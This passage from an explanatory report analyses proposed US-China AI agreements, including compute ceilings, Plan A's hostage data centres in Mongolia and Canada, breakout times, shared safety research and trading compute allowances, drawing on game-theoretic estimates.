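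This is probably the easiest compromise to present in both capitals, because each side could point to a number it liked. But it would make the agreement less stable in Gan's model, where the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond to a breakout. Under the square-root rule, China's research speed would rise from 38 to 67 percent of the American speed over three years. A follower at 71 percent catches up in about six months in the model, so the American response window would probably be too short by then, unless monitoring had become cheaper. The United States would also have a reason to leave early, since its position would get worse every year.

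### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A is meant to even out the risks without taking chips away from anyone. New American data centres would go in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each would work only while it received encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. If one side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages or destroy the buildings.

In principle, moving chips to a third country where the other side could disable them could equalise breakout times at a much lower cost than scrapping them. If the United States kept 2 million H100e at home and moved the other 12 million to Mongolia, it could keep using all 14 million for business. If China could disable the 12 million at once, the United States would have only 2 million left for a breakout, the same as China, and each country would need 205 days.

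Plan A doesn't go that far, because it covers only chips made after the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published the plan, explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that if the deal fails, the world should return to roughly where it was before. For China, this means returning to a large disadvantage. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 percent. The older chips that each country keeps in storage, out of the other's reach, are split 80 to 8 in America's favour. If China responded to an American breakout by destroying the new data centres, its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

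China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat. Forethought points out that nuclear deterrence works because each side fears that the other would strike back. Here the same fear would discourage each side from punishing a violation. A few days of hesitation could be fatal, because Plan A lets chips accumulate for years. Using the AI Futures Project's assumptions, Forethought calculates that AI would improve itself 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040.

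Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation, as a possible fix. This would make the threat more believable. However, Friedman warns that a false alarm or the fear of a first strike could lead to the rapid destruction of such vulnerable sites, and automatic bombing would add to that danger. Friedman also objects that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and might refuse.

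### Sharing the benefits

An agreement would be easier to keep if the weaker side expected to gain more from it than from a race. In Gan's example, a leader that expects 55 percent of the control over advanced AI needs a response window of at least 8.9 months if the agreement divides control as a race would. If the leader promised an equal share instead, the same formulas give a minimum of about seven months, and cooperation would last until about month 18 instead of month 10.8. The leader would still be better off than in a race.

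Sharing safety research could help both countries without changing who is ahead. Gan considers a term that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same reduction to the riskier payoffs in the game shortens the minimum window from 6.9 to 5.4 months. The benefit would remain as long as the extra inspections raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

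Payments might be a simpler way to make the terms fair. Plan A includes a system that would let countries trade permission to expand their computing power. Under equal ceilings of 8 million H100e, China could rent its 6 million unused allowances to the United States until China had enough chips to need them. American companies could keep their chips, and China would have both an income and formal equality. However, the breakout times would stay at 81 and 205 days, so the payments would compensate China without making it safer.
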